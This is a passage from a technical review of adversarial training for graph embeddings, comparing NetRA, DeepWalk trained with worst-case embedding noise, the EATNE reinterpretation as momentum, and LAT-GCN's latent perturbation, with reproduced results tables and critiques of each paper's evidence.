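2. The critic takes several gradient steps to widen the gap between the two mean scores, with clipping after each one.
3. The generator takes one step to raise the critic's score on its artificial codes.

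ARGA and Adversarial Network Embedding treat draws from the prior as real samples and the encoder's codes as fakes, whereas NetRA treats the encoder's codes as real and the generator's as fakes. The important difference is that NetRA's target distribution can change during training. Swapping the real and fake sets does not affect the Wasserstein distance, because it only flips the sign of the best f.

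In Yu and colleagues' formulas, the encoder also moves, stepping against λ₂ times the gradient of the critic's mean score on its codes to lower that score. With f(x) = −x, lowering the score means raising the codes, so 0 and 1 move up towards 2 and 3, while the generator moves 2 and 3 down.

The published algorithm is ambiguous about whether the encoder update includes the critic's term. It computes only the reconstruction and locality losses before the update, but it refers to the gradient formula that includes the critic. Without the critic's term, the generator would imitate the embeddings, but the adversarial part would not influence them. ARAE's algorithm avoids the ambiguity with a separate step that trains the encoder against the critic.

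A learned target distribution also constrains the embeddings less than a fixed one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but they found that a simple generator still regularised the encoder considerably. This may be because a small network can only turn Gaussian noise into fairly smooth distributions.

### Results on three tasks

Yu and colleagues tested NetRA on six networks without node features. They used four for link prediction: messages between students (UCI), dependencies between Java classes (JDK), friendships between bloggers (BLOG) and co-authorships in computer science (DBLP). They hid half the links and scored each pair of nodes by the distance between their vectors. The baselines were DeepWalk; Adversarial Network Embedding; node2vec, which biases its random walks; spectral clustering, which computes embeddings from a matrix of the graph; and SDNE, an autoencoder with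 a locality loss but no adversarial term.

| Method | UCI, AUC | JDK, AUC | BLOG, AUC | DBLP, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 0.613 | 0.669 | 0.601 | 0.574 |
| DeepWalk | 0.688 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.861 |
| node2vec | 0.604 | 0.867 | 0.811 | 0.827 |
| SDNE | 0.781 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.771 |
| Adversarial Network Embedding | 0.640 | 0.741 | 0.703 | 0.794 |
| NetRA | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.890 |

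NetRA led the best baseline by 0.107 on UCI and by 0.025 to 0.052 on the other datasets. The scoring method probably helped, because NetRA's locality loss directly shortens the distances between linked nodes, while DeepWalk trains on dot products. The scoring method cannot explain the whole lead, since SDNE also has a locality loss and scored much lower.

For network reconstruction, Yu and colleagues ranked pairs of nodes by distance and checked how many of the closest pairs were actually linked. On UCI and BLOG, NetRA was more precise than DeepWalk and node2vec at most cut-offs. For multi-label classification, they predicted the biological states of proteins (PPI, 50 labels) and the parts of speech of words in Wikipedia (WIKI, 40 labels), training a classifier on 10% to 50% of the labels. On PPI, NetRA's micro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall over all labels, was more than 10%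 above the baselines' for every share of labels used. NetRA also scored higher than the baselines on WIKI.

The baselines did not include simple rules such as counting common neighbours. *Benchmarking Network Embedding Models for Link Prediction* (2020) found that such rules perform excellently on most datasets, so outperforming other embedding methods does not show that NetRA is the best way to predict links.

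### How much the adversarial term contributes

Yu and colleagues also trained versions of NetRA, removing or replacing one main part at a time. They report obvious overfitting without the adversarial term, but also with a simpler network in place of the LSTM. They show these results only as curves. They did not test the same autoencoder with a fixed Gaussian prior, which would have isolated the benefit of a learned distribution. Comparing NetRA with Adversarial Network Embedding is a poor substitute because that model also lacks the LSTM and the locality loss.

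An independent test found a much smaller advantage over a fixed prior. In *Latent Network Embedding via Adversarial Auto-encoders*, Lei, Shi and Niu (2021) also hid half the links, but trained a classifier on features of each pair of nodes, built by multiplying the two nodes' vectors entry by entry or by squaring the differences between their entries. Their networks included ADV, a record of trust between members of an online community.

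| Pair features | Method | PPI, AUC | ADV, AUC | JDK, AUC | BLOG, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Adversarial Network Embedding | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.929 | 0.866 |
| Products | NetRA | 0.832 | 0.898 | 0.915 | 0.853 |
| Squared differences | Adversarial Network Embedding | 0.830 | 0.859 | 0.852 | 0.763 |
| Squared differences | NetRA | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.895 | 0.909 |

NetRA won four of the eight comparisons. On JDK and BLOG, the two networks that both studies used for link prediction, it won with squared differences and lost with products. Its large lead on those networks in the original paper therefore depends at least partly on scoring pairs by distance.

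Lei and colleagues also removed the adversarial term from their own model, which has the same kind of generator and clipped critic as NetRA. This made its classification of bloggers' interests only slightly worse. Removing the model's other main component, a method for inferring unobserved ties, made performance much worse.

The critic alone seems to add little as well. *Wasserstein Adversarially Regularized Graph Autoencoder* (Liang and Gao, 2021) gave ARGA a Wasserstein critic but kept the Gaussian prior. Its AUC for link prediction was higher than ARGA's by 0.5 points on Cora and 1.0 on Citeseer, and lower by 0.3 on PubMed. Liang and Gao copied the baselines from the ARGA paper, so these gains are as uncertain as ARGA's own. Their encoder as written ends in a ReLU, which never outputs negative numbers, so its codes could not match a Gaussian centred on zero. A close match to the prior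 is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

### Robustness to altered inputs

Yu and colleagues call their embeddings robust to sparse samples of walks. They tested no attack, either on the graph or on the embeddings.

The nearest evidence comes from text. Zhao and colleagues swapped words in sentences and measured how well ARAE and an ordinary autoencoder recovered the originals. ARAE's error was higher on unaltered sentences (2.19 against 1.06), but lower after one swap (4.07 against 4.51) and lower by a wider margin after four (7.47 against 9.97). Adversarial regularisation thus made the encoder less sensitive to small changes in a discrete input, but reconstruction of clean data was less accurate. The swaps were not worst-case changes, however, and nobody has shown that the result holds for NetRA on altered graphs.

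## DeepWalk trained with worst-case noise on its embeddings

ARGA and NetRA constrain the overall distribution of embeddings, so neither protects against small, harmful changes to a single vector. In 2019, Dai and colleagues addressed this by training DeepWalk with worst-case noise on its vectors. Their method adds only a gradient computation to each training step, with no discriminator or generator, and they reported gains of about 5% in link prediction and node classification. Du, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improvement of Adversarial Training for Network Embedding*, reran the method and found much smaller gains. They also argued that the noise works mainly like momentum, a standard way to speed up training.

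### DeepWalk with negative sampling

DeepWalk turns its random walks into training pairs. It slides a window along each walk and pairs the node in the middle, called the target, with every other node in the window, called a context. If the window reaches one step in each direction, a walk through papers 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives the pairs (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Training then adjusts the vectors so that each target predicts its contexts.

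An exact prediction would require scoring every node in the graph at every step. Perozzi and colleagues avoided this with hierarchical softmax, which places the nodes at the leaves of a binary tree and predicts which branch to take at each fork. In a graph of a million nodes, this replaces a million scores with about 20 yes-or-no decisions.

Dai and colleagues used negative sampling instead, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues introduced for word embeddings in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). It reduces the task to telling real pairs from random ones. Each node has a target vector u, which serves as its embedding, and a context vector c. For each real pair, the algorithm draws K random nodes, called negatives, and minimises

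loss = −log sigmoid(c · u) − sum over the negatives of log sigmoid(−c′ · u)

where c′ is the context vector of a negative. The loss falls when the dot product of the real pair grows and when the dot products with the negatives shrink. The chance of drawing a node is proportional to its number of links raised to the power 3/4, so paper 3, with three links, comes up 2.3 times as often as paper 4, with one.

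### Computing the noise

Suppose a target has the vector u = (1, 0) and one of its contexts has the vector c = (0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.5, its sigmoid is 0.622, and the loss for the pair, ignoring negative samples, is 0.474. The gradient of this loss with respect to u is −(1 − 0.622) · c, or (−0.189, −0.189). It points directly away from c because moving the target away from its context makes the prediction worse.

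With a noise budget of 0.2, the fast gradient step rescales this to n = (−0.141, −0.141). The perturbed target is (0.859, −0.141), its dot product with c is 0.359, and the loss rises to 0.530. Dai and colleagues also perturb the context vector. Its noise here is (−0.2, 0), and perturbing both vectors raises the loss to 0.604.

For a real pair, noise on u alone lowers the dot product by ε · ‖c‖, which here is 0.2 × 0.707 = 0.141. To reach the same loss as without noise, the unperturbed dot product must be larger by this margin. For a negative pair, the noise moves u towards c′, so training has to push the two further apart. A node that occurs in several pairs of a batch gets a single noise vector based on the sum of its gradients, which is a compromise between its pairs.

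The size of the margin depends on the scale of the vectors. If u and c both double in length, their dot product rises fourfold to 2, but noise on u lowers it by only 0.283, or 14% instead of 28%. Miyato and colleagues normalised word embeddings to prevent this, but Dai and colleagues do not normalise their vectors.

The full objective is

L(Θ) + λ · L(Θ + n)

where Θ stands for all target and context vectors, n for the noise and λ for the weight of the perturbed loss, which Dai and colleagues set to 1. Training proceeds as follows:

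1. The algorithm trains ordinary DeepWalk to obtain starting values.
2. It generates new walks and picks a batch of 1,024 pairs.
3. It computes the gradient of the ordinary loss for every vector in the batch and rescales each gradient to length ε.
4. It updates the vectors to reduce both losses, treating the noise as fixed, and returns to step 2, with new walks once the pairs run out.

### Less noise for closely related nodes

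Noise on a real pair could also prevent two closely related nodes from getting similar vectors. Dai and colleagues therefore multiply the noise on each real pair by a factor Φ between 0 and 1, which is smaller for more closely related nodes, and apply the full noise to negative pairs.

To compute Φ, let T be the adjacency matrix with each row divided by the node's number of links, so that its entries are the probabilities of moving from one node to another in one random step. The matrix R = T + T² adds the probabilities for two steps. With N nodes, the closeness of nodes i and j is

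M(i, j) = log( N · R(i, j) / total of column j of R ), or 0 if this is negative

and Φ(i, j) = 1 − M(i, j) / (largest entry of M).

In the four-paper graph, papers 1 and 2 are the closest pair, so their Φ is 0 and their real pairs get no noise. With paper 3 as the target and paper 4 as the context, Φ is 0.13. Papers 1 and 4, which have no link, get the full noise (Φ = 1). Paper 1 with paper 3 as its context also gets the full noise, although the two are linked. This is because walks from every paper often reach paper 3, so reaching it from paper 1 doesn't indicate a special relationship.

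Φ measures how much more often two nodes co-occur than their overall popularity would suggest. The idea is plausible, but Dai and colleagues did not test a version with the same noise budget for every pair, so it is unclear how much Φ contributes.

### Noise in the direction of other nodes

A perturbed embedding usually matches no node in the graph. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) addressed the same problem for words in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*. They allowed noise only along the directions from a word to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, so they could read a perturbation as replacing one word with another. Dai and colleagues adapted this to graphs as "interpretable" adversarial training.

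For each node, they find the five nodes with the nearest embeddings, using the vectors from the initial training. Let d₁ to d₅ be vectors of length 1 that point from the node to these neighbours. The noise is

n = w₁ · d₁ + … + w₅ · d₅

where the fast gradient step chooses the weights w, limited to a total length of ε. The idea is that moving a node's vector towards a neighbour's resembles replacing one node with the other in a training pair.

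However, the formula allows negative weights. Suppose the node at (1, 0) has neighbours at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The directions are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and with the gradient from the earlier example and a budget of 0.2, the weights are −0.141 and 0.141. The noise moves the node towards the second neighbour and away from the first, and moving away from a neighbour does not correspond to any replacement. Even with positive weights, the noise mixes several directions and usually moves the node to a point between other nodes. Replacing a node also changes a training pair, which is not the same as changing an edge.

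In this example the restricted noise equals the unrestricted noise, because two directions are enough to reach any point in a plane. The real embeddings had 128 dimensions, and five directions, if they were random, would capture only about a fifth of the gradient's length (the square root of 5/128). This may explain why Dai and colleagues set ε to 5 for this variant but used values between 0.5 and 1.1 for unrestricted noise.

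### Tests of worst-case and random noise

To motivate the method, Dai and colleagues added noise to finished DeepWalk embeddings and classified nodes from the perturbed vectors. On Cora, with 80% of the papers labeled and ε = 2.0, accuracy fell by 3.35% with random noise and by 16.25% with worst-case noise. The worst-case noise was worst for DeepWalk's loss, so noise designed to fool the classifier might have lowered accuracy further. Dai and colleagues concluded that embeddings that withstand such noise should generalise better, but this does not follow from the test. They did not repeat the test on embeddings trained with noise, so they did not measure whether that training made the embeddings more resistant.

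In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues compared several versions of DeepWalk on ordinary graphs. For link prediction, they hid 20% of the links and trained a classifier on the entry-by-entry products of two nodes' vectors. For node classification, they varied the share of labeled nodes from 1% to 90% in 18 steps. The accuracies below are averages over these steps.

| Method | Cora, AUC | Citeseer, AUC | Wiki, AUC | Cora, accuracy (%) | Citeseer, accuracy (%) | Wiki, accuracy (%) |
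|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, original code | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 65.3 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| DeepWalk with negative sampling | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.648 | 74.4 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
| … and random noise | 0.606 | 0.608 | 0.645 | 74.7 | 52.3 | 56.5 |
| … and worst-case noise | 0.644 | 0.656 | 0.665 | 78.0 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| … and noise along neighbour directions | 0.655 | 0.653 | 0.660 | 76.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
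| Adversarial Network Embedding | 0.552 | 0.606 | 0.511 | 73.6 | 52.0 | 57.2 |

Dai and colleagues report that classification accuracy rose over their own DeepWalk baseline by a relative 5.06% on Cora (3.6 percentage points), 6.45% on Citeseer (3.3 points) and 5.21% on Wiki (2.8 points). In link prediction, the average gain was 4.62% across these three networks and two networks of physics co-authors. The noise helped classification most when few nodes had labels. On Cora, it added 4.9 points with 1% of the papers labeled and 1.1 points with 90%.

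The most informative control uses random noise with the same budgets as the worst-case version. Its scores are almost the same as those without noise, so the benefit comes from the direction of the noise. In 128 dimensions, random noise typically changes a pair's dot product by about 9% as much as worst-case noise of the same length, and it is as likely to raise the dot product as to lower it.

Restricting the noise to neighbour directions did not reduce the gain in link prediction, which averaged 4.60%. In classification, the gains fell to 2.35% on Cora, 4.50% on Citeseer and 2.62% on Wiki. Dai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and regularisation.

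The choice of baseline affects these results. Switching from the original DeepWalk code to the paper's own version raised accuracy on Cora by 9 points, far more than the noise did. In link prediction, the original code was slightly better, and the average gain from worst-case noise falls from 4.6% to about 2.8% when measured against it.

The AUC scores are also low, at most 0.67 on these three graphs, while the plain graph autoencoder of Kipf and Welling reached 0.91 on Cora. That model also uses the words in each paper, so the comparison is not fair to DeepWalk. The test itself probably lowers the scores too, because the classifier trains on links that DeepWalk has already fitted, and hidden links may look quite different. Such a test would favor a method that reduces overfitting.

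The noise budget ε needs tuning, because performance rose with ε up to a point and then dropped sharply. The best values were 1.1 for Citeseer, 0.9 for Cora and about 0.5 for Wiki, which have 1.39, 1.95 and 4.91 links per node. Denser graphs may therefore need less noise, although Dai and colleagues caution that this rests on three datasets. They mention no separate validation data, and the budgets in their main tests are the same as or close to the best ones from this search, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. Putting too much weight λ on the perturbed loss also hurt performance, and accuracy on Wiki fell sharply when λ reached 10.

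Worst-case noise helped at every embedding size Dai and colleagues tried, from 2 to 512, though only slightly at 2. They suggest that such a small model has too little capacity to overfit. DeepWalk's scores barely improved after 10 passes over the data, but adding noise from that point on clearly raised them. On Cora, however, link prediction got slightly worse after about 40 passes with noise.

All of these tests used unaltered graphs. Dai and colleagues discuss Nettack and other attacks on graph models and criticise earlier research for proposing attacks without defences, but they did not test their method against any attack.

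### Noise compared with a discriminator

The table also includes Adversarial Network Embedding, the 2017 method with a discriminator. Its AUC was lower than that of DeepWalk without noise on all five graphs, and its classification accuracy was about the same. DeepWalk trained with worst-case noise did better than Adversarial Network Embedding on every graph in both tasks.

The size of worst-case noise's lead over Adversarial Network Embedding is uncertain because reported results for the latter vary. With 10% of the papers in Cora labeled, Dai and colleagues reported an accuracy of 76.9% for Adversarial Network Embedding in 2017, but the 2019 comparison reported 73.8%. Worst-case noise scored 77.7%, so its lead would shrink from 3.9 points to 0.8 if the earlier figure is right.

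The ranking of the baselines also changed between the two papers. Quanyu Dai, the lead author of both, later included both sets of experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Effective Representation Learning for Graph-Structured Data with Adversarial Learning* (Dai, 2020). In the earlier experiments, Adversarial Network Embedding beat node2vec in almost every classification test. In the later experiments, node2vec was more accurate on Cora for most proportions of labeled nodes. Small differences between these methods therefore depend on how carefully each was set up.

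The two methods also start from different models, the discriminator from a small neural network and worst-case noise from a lookup table. With 10% of Cora labeled, worst-case noise added 4.5 points to its base model in 2019, and the discriminator added more than twice that to its own in 2017. But the discriminator's base model was about 7 points less accurate, which left more room for improvement. A fair test would add each method separately to the same lookup table, which neither paper did.

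*AdvSGM* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines a discriminator with noise to protect privacy, since published embeddings can reveal whether a particular person is in the training data. It turns random noise into vectors of artificial neighbours and trains the embeddings partly to distinguish these from real neighbours. It adjusts the weights of the two training tasks so that each update receives enough noise to satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one node barely changes the probability of any result. Worst-case noise could not provide this guarantee, because its direction is calculated from the private links.

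### Noise on parameters instead of inputs

Du and colleagues point out that the usual explanation for why adversarial training helps in image recognition does not apply to DeepWalk. In image recognition, the noise perturbs the input, and researchers usually say that training on it makes the model's output smoother around each training example. In DeepWalk, the noise perturbs the model's own parameters.

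Seen this way, the method is a rule for updating parameters. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, gradient descent on the full objective gives

Θ(t+1) = Θ(t) − η · [ ∇L(Θ(t)) + λ · ∇L(Θ(t) + n(t)) ]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Each step combines the gradient at the current position with the gradient at a nearby position where the loss is higher.

Du and colleagues compare this with momentum, which adds a share μ of the previous update to the current one. Without the terms older than one step, momentum follows ∇L(Θ(t)) + μ · ∇L(Θ(t−1)). The two rules would match, with λ replacing μ, if the worst-case noise moved the embeddings back to their previous position, so that n(t) = Θ(t−1) − Θ(t).

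Their theorem is meant to show that this is approximately true late in training. Suppose that the gradient is never longer than δ and that moving a distance s changes it by at most l · s. Then the worst loss within the noise budget is close to the loss one step earlier:

| max L(Θ(t) + n) − L(Θ(t−1)) | ≤ (1 + ληl) · εδ + η(1 + λ) · δ²

Near convergence, δ and the right-hand side are both small. Du and colleagues infer from this that the noise leads back to the previous position.

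The inference is weak, because two points can have the same loss without being close together. When the gradient is nearly zero, many different perturbations give almost the same loss. Du and colleagues themselves call a return to the previous position only a sufficient condition for the two losses to match.

Gradient descent steps also differ from the adversarial noise in length. At the 2019 learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of length 1 moves a vector by about 0.001, while the noise on Cora had a length of up to 0.9. Gradient descent steps shrink as the gradient approaches zero, whereas the fast gradient step always has the maximum allowed length.

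The directions can still agree if the gradient has hardly turned. The noise follows the current gradient, and the last step went against the previous gradient, so the noise then points back along the last step. But this need not happen. *Momentum-SAM* (Becker, Altrock and Risse, 2024) found in image models that a training step tends to overshoot the lowest point in its direction. On the next batch of data, going further in that direction then raises the loss and going back lowers it, the opposite of what Du and colleagues assume.

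Becker and colleagues also provide a test of whether noise on parameters is merely a form of momentum. They trained image classifiers with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which applies the same worst-case step to all of a network's weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one of their networks classified 84.16% of the images correctly with SAM and 82.00% with Nesterov momentum, a refined version of ordinary momentum. SAM should not have had this lead if the noise did only what momentum does. The usual explanation is that SAM finds "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and that these generalise better. Becker and colleagues note that this is disputed because other researchers have shown that sharp solutions can also generalise. Nobody in this debate has tested whether worst-case noise makes DeepWalk's solutions flatter.

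### The momentum experiment

To support their theory, Du and colleagues trained DeepWalk with momentum and no noise, and compared it with adversarial training under plain gradient descent. These are the mean accuracies over the same 18 shares of labeled nodes, along with those of the DeepWalk baseline from their main experiments:

| Training method | Cora (%) | Citeseer (%) | Wiki (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
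| DeepWalk with momentum | 76.32 | 51.56 | 56.87 |
| Worst-case noise, plain gradient descent | 74.48 | 51.47 | 56.71 |
| DeepWalk baseline | 74.55 | 51.76 | 57.81 |

Du and colleagues conclude from the similar scores that the two methods are similar in practice. But they tuned the learning rate only for momentum, using a different value on each dataset, from 0.0276 on Citeseer to 0.4524 on Cora. For adversarial training, they kept the rate of 0.001 from the 2019 paper throughout. Momentum's lead on Cora may be due only to this tuning.

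On Cora, the ranking also changes with the share of labeled nodes, which the averages don't show. With 1% labeled, momentum scored 63.32% and worst-case noise 55.06%. With 90% labeled, noise led 85.42% to 83.51%, and it also led at 90% on the other two datasets. The reversal on Cora suggests that the two methods work differently.

The experiment lacks a run of plain gradient descent with neither noise nor momentum, which would show whether either helped. Adversarial training scored slightly below the DeepWalk baseline on all three datasets, so there was no improvement here to attribute to momentum.

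Momentum also probably doesn't explain the 2019 gains. Du and colleagues say that the original method used the Adam optimiser, which already keeps a running average of past gradients. If Dai and colleagues also trained their DeepWalk baseline with Adam, the baseline had momentum too, and the noise must have added something else.

### Saturation and the sine function

Du and colleagues argue that extra momentum would help DeepWalk in particular because the sigmoid function is almost flat for large dot products. Once a pair reaches this flat part, called the saturation region, its gradient nearly disappears and training can hardly improve its vectors.

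They derive how similar a linked pair should ideally become. Let S be the sigmoid of the pair's dot product, w the number of times the pair occurs in the training data, d₁ and d₂ the two nodes' numbers of links, and D the sum of these numbers over all nodes. The random draws produce the same pair as a negative about K · d₁ · d₂ / D times, so its total loss is

−w · log S − (K · d₁ · d₂ / D) · log(1 − S)

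Setting the derivative to zero gives

S = w / (w + K · d₁ · d₂ / D)

This assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every pair to reach its own ideal value, and that nodes are sampled as negatives in proportion to their number of links. In the simplest case, w is 1 for linked pairs.

Cora has 5,278 links in this version, so D is 10,556. For two linked papers with four links each and K = 5, S is 0.992, which requires a dot product of 4.9. The factor 1 − S, which scales the gradient for a real pair, is then 0.0075, compared with 0.5 at a dot product of zero. For two papers with 100 links each, S would be 0.17. But most nodes in real networks have few links, so Du and colleagues argue that most linked pairs are in the saturation region.

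Worst-case noise could help there without resembling momentum. Suppose the two vectors point in the same direction and each has a length of 2.2, which gives a dot product of 4.9. Noise of length 0.9 on both shortens them to 1.3 and lowers the dot product to 1.7, where the sigmoid is much steeper. The gradient on each vector becomes about 12 times as large, so the perturbed loss keeps moving the pair closer together after the ordinary loss has almost stopped doing so. The factor Φ weakens this effect for the most closely related nodes.

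On Cora and Wiki, Du and colleagues found that the embeddings of related nodes had much higher cosine similarity with adversarial training than with ordinary DeepWalk. This fits their argument about saturation, but the safety margin that the noise imposes would also produce this result, so it does not show that momentum is the cause.

If saturation is the problem, replacing the sigmoid should help more directly. Du and colleagues do this in a method called EATNE, which keeps the worst-case noise but computes the similarity of a pair as

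½ · ( 1 + sin( π/2 · x ) ) + a small constant

where x is a weighted sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, with weights that the model learns. The constant prevents the logarithm of zero. A sigmoid reaches 1 only for an infinitely large dot product, whereas the sine function reaches its maximum at x = 1. At a similarity of 0.99, the sigmoid has a slope of about 0.01 and the sine function one of about 0.16.

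The sine function has the drawback of rising and falling repeatedly. The similarity is back near zero at x = 3 and near 1 again at x = 5. Du and colleagues consider this an advantage, because training can settle on any of the peaks. They also normalise the products within each batch to keep x in a suitable range at the start.

### Smaller gains in the rerun

In their main experiments, Du and colleagues compared DeepWalk, adversarial training and EATNE on the three datasets from 2019. The table shows mean accuracies over the same 18 shares of labeled nodes.

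| Dataset | 2019, DeepWalk (%) | 2019, worst-case noise (%) | Rerun, DeepWalk (%) | Rerun, worst-case noise (%) | Rerun, EATNE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.38 | 78.00 | 74.55 | 75.14 | 76.93 |
| Citeseer | 51.83 | 55.15 | 51.76 | 53.14 | 54.87 |
| Wiki | 56.44 | 59.24 | 57.81 | 57.83 | 59.14 |

In the rerun, worst-case noise raised accuracy by 0.59 points on Cora, 1.38 on Citeseer and 0.02 on Wiki. On Cora and Citeseer, the DeepWalk baselines are close to those of 2019, so a stronger baseline cannot explain the smaller gains there. On Wiki, the new baseline was 1.4 points higher, which accounts for about half of the difference. Du and colleagues chose the noise budget, learning rate and weight λ by random search, which may have missed the best combination. The 2019 results may also have benefited from noise budgets that suited the test data.

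Link prediction results were similarly mixed. Worst-case noise raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.647 on Cora, from 0.525 to 0.532 on Wiki and from 0.503 to 0.523 on PubMed, but lowered it from 0.528 to 0.520 on Citeseer. Most of these scores are close to chance. Dai and colleagues had reported higher scores for DeepWalk on what appears to be the same test, 0.609 on Citeseer and 0.648 on Wiki, so the two studies must have differed in some way that neither describes.

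EATNE had the highest mean accuracy in the rerun on all three datasets, and the highest AUC on all four graphs. On Cora, it beat worst-case noise with a sigmoid by 1.79 points, three times the gain from adding the noise. But Du and colleagues did not test the sine function without noise, so it is unclear whether EATNE needs the noise. EATNE's accuracy is also slightly lower on every dataset than Dai and colleagues reported in 2019 for worst-case noise with a sigmoid.

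## LAT-GCN: worst-case noise in the hidden layer of a graph convolutional network

Noise on an embedding perturbs a trainable parameter in DeepWalk, but a computed activation in a graph convolutional network. *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks* (Jin and Zhang, 2019) applies worst-case noise to the first hidden layer of such a network. The method, LAT-GCN, is meant to protect against changes to both features and links without searching for a harmful graph during training.

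The 2019 paper appeared at a workshop. Jin and Zhang followed it with an 18-page ECML PKDD conference paper, *Robust Training of Graph Convolutional Networks via Latent Perturbation* (2020). *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes the later version in the same terms, as adversarial training that perturbs latent representations instead of the graph.

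### Why the first hidden layer

By 2019, other researchers had trained GCNs on worst-case changes to the feature matrix X. But attacks like Nettack and Metattack mostly change links, which this training does not change. Training on attacked graphs would address this, but every training step would need a new attack, and Jin and Zhang considered the existing attacks on links far too slow for that.

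They borrowed their solution from Miyato and colleagues, who perturbed word embeddings because words are discrete. The closest equivalent to word embeddings in a GCN is H(1), the output of the first layer. In the four-paper graph, changing a word in paper 4 or deleting its link to paper 3 alters paper 4's row of H(1), so noise on that row might stand for either kind of change. In their 2020 review, Jin and colleagues (led by a different Jin) give the same two reasons for perturbing H(1), that it is continuous and that it contains information from both features and links.

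The usual two-layer GCN has only this one hidden layer. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later perturbed every hidden embedding.

### From a min-max problem to a penalty

Jin and Zhang start from the standard objective of adversarial training, applied to the hidden layer:

min over θ of max over ζ of f(H(1) + ζ)

Here θ is the weights and f is the loss, computed from the hidden layer onwards. The noise ζ (zeta) is a matrix of the same shape as H(1), and each of its rows has Euclidean norm at most ε. On Cora, with the 16 hidden units that Kipf and Welling used, ζ contains 43,328 numbers.

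Noise at one paper also changes the scores of the papers it is linked to, because the second layer averages neighbours' hidden vectors. The search therefore has to cover all nodes at once. To make it cheaper, Jin and Zhang replace the min-max objective with the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

f(H(1)) + γ · R

R = max over ζ of ‖ Â · (H(1) + ζ) · W(2) − Â · H(1) · W(2) ‖²

W(2) is the weight matrix of the second layer (Jin and Zhang number the two matrices 1 and 2), γ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. R is thus the largest change that permitted noise can cause in the network's class scores. Multiplying out the first term gives Â · H(1) · W(2) + Â · ζ · W(2). The part with H(1) cancels, which leaves

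R = max over ζ of ‖ Â · ζ · W(2) ‖²

The cancellation is exact, because the second layer is linear up to the softmax and the penalty compares scores before the softmax.

This replacement also changes the definition of the worst noise, from the noise that most increases the loss to the noise that most changes the scores. Reversing the sign of ζ leaves R unchanged, so noise that moves a paper towards its correct topic counts as much as noise that moves it away. R also includes changes that don't affect predictions, such as adding the same amount to every class score. But it needs no labels, so Jin and Zhang could apply it to both training and test nodes. In this respect it resembles the virtual adversarial training that Miyato and colleagues used for text.

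### The worst noise in a graph with two nodes

For a graph of two nodes joined by one edge, and a network with one hidden unit and one output, W(2) is a single number w. Adding self-loops gives each node two links, so all four entries of Â are ½. Each node's score is then w times the average of the two hidden values.

If both nodes get noise of ε, the average rises by ε and both scores change by εw, so the penalty term, the sum of the squared changes, is 2ε²w². If one node gets ε and the other −ε, the average stays the same and the penalty is zero. Noise of ε on one node alone gives a penalty of ½ε²w², a quarter of the value for equal noise.

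The worst noise is therefore noise that neighbours share, since averaging reduces noise that differs between them. This also applies to larger graphs. If every node has four links, each score depends on an equal average of five hidden vectors, and independent random noise on those vectors would produce, on average, a fifth of the squared change that shared noise does.

### An exact formula for the penalty

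Jin and Zhang search for the worst ζ numerically, but the maximum has an exact formula, which their paper does not give. Let s be the largest singular value of W(2), which is the largest factor by which multiplication by W(2) can lengthen a vector. Multiplying a noise vector of length ε by W(2) then gives a vector of length at most s · ε. The score change at node i is a sum of these vectors over the node and its neighbours, weighted by entries of Â, which are never negative. The sum is longest when all the vectors have length s · ε and point the same way, and its length is then s · ε · aᵢ, where aᵢ is the sum of row i of Â.

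Every node reaches this limit at once if all nodes receive the same noise vector, pointing in the direction that W(2) stretches most. The penalty is therefore

R = ε² · s² · (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_N²)

In the two-node graph, both row sums are 1 and s² is w², which gives 2ε²w² as before.

The formula does not include H(1), the node features or the first layer's weights. It depends on the graph only through the sum in brackets, which never exceeds the number of nodes. For the four-paper graph, the sum is 3.95. Deleting the link between papers 1 and 2 lowers it to 3.90, so the penalty falls by only about 1%. Since the sum stays fixed during training, it only scales the penalty, as γ does. The penalty therefore cannot give extra protection to a poorly connected paper or against a suspicious link.

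LAT-GCN therefore regularises the weights. The standard method, weight decay, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix. LAT-GCN penalises only the largest singular value. In their released code, *LATGCN*, Jin and Zhang describe the method as a GCN "with sensitivity as regularizer", which fits the formula well. Kipf and Welling's GCN already applies weight decay, but only to the first layer. Jin and Zhang did not report a natural control, which would have been to extend weight decay to the second layer.

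The network can also reduce the penalty without becoming less sensitive to its inputs. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 makes the penalty 100 times smaller but leaves every score unchanged, because ReLU preserves positive scaling. LAT-GCN has no normalisation step to prevent this, unlike Miyato and colleagues' method for text. Jin and Zhang say they kept the original GCN settings, which include weight decay on the first layer. This discourages large weights in that layer, so it probably limited the problem in their experiments.

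### How training alternates

Jin and Zhang's algorithm repeats two steps until the loss settles:

1. With the weights fixed, the Adam optimiser adjusts ζ to make ‖ Â · ζ · W(2) ‖² as large as possible.
2. With ζ fixed, Adam takes one step on the weights to reduce f(H(1)) + γ · ‖ Â · ζ · W(2) ‖².

The second step can treat ζ as fixed because, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The penalty contains only W(2), so it does not directly affect the first layer's weights, which change only to reduce the ordinary loss.

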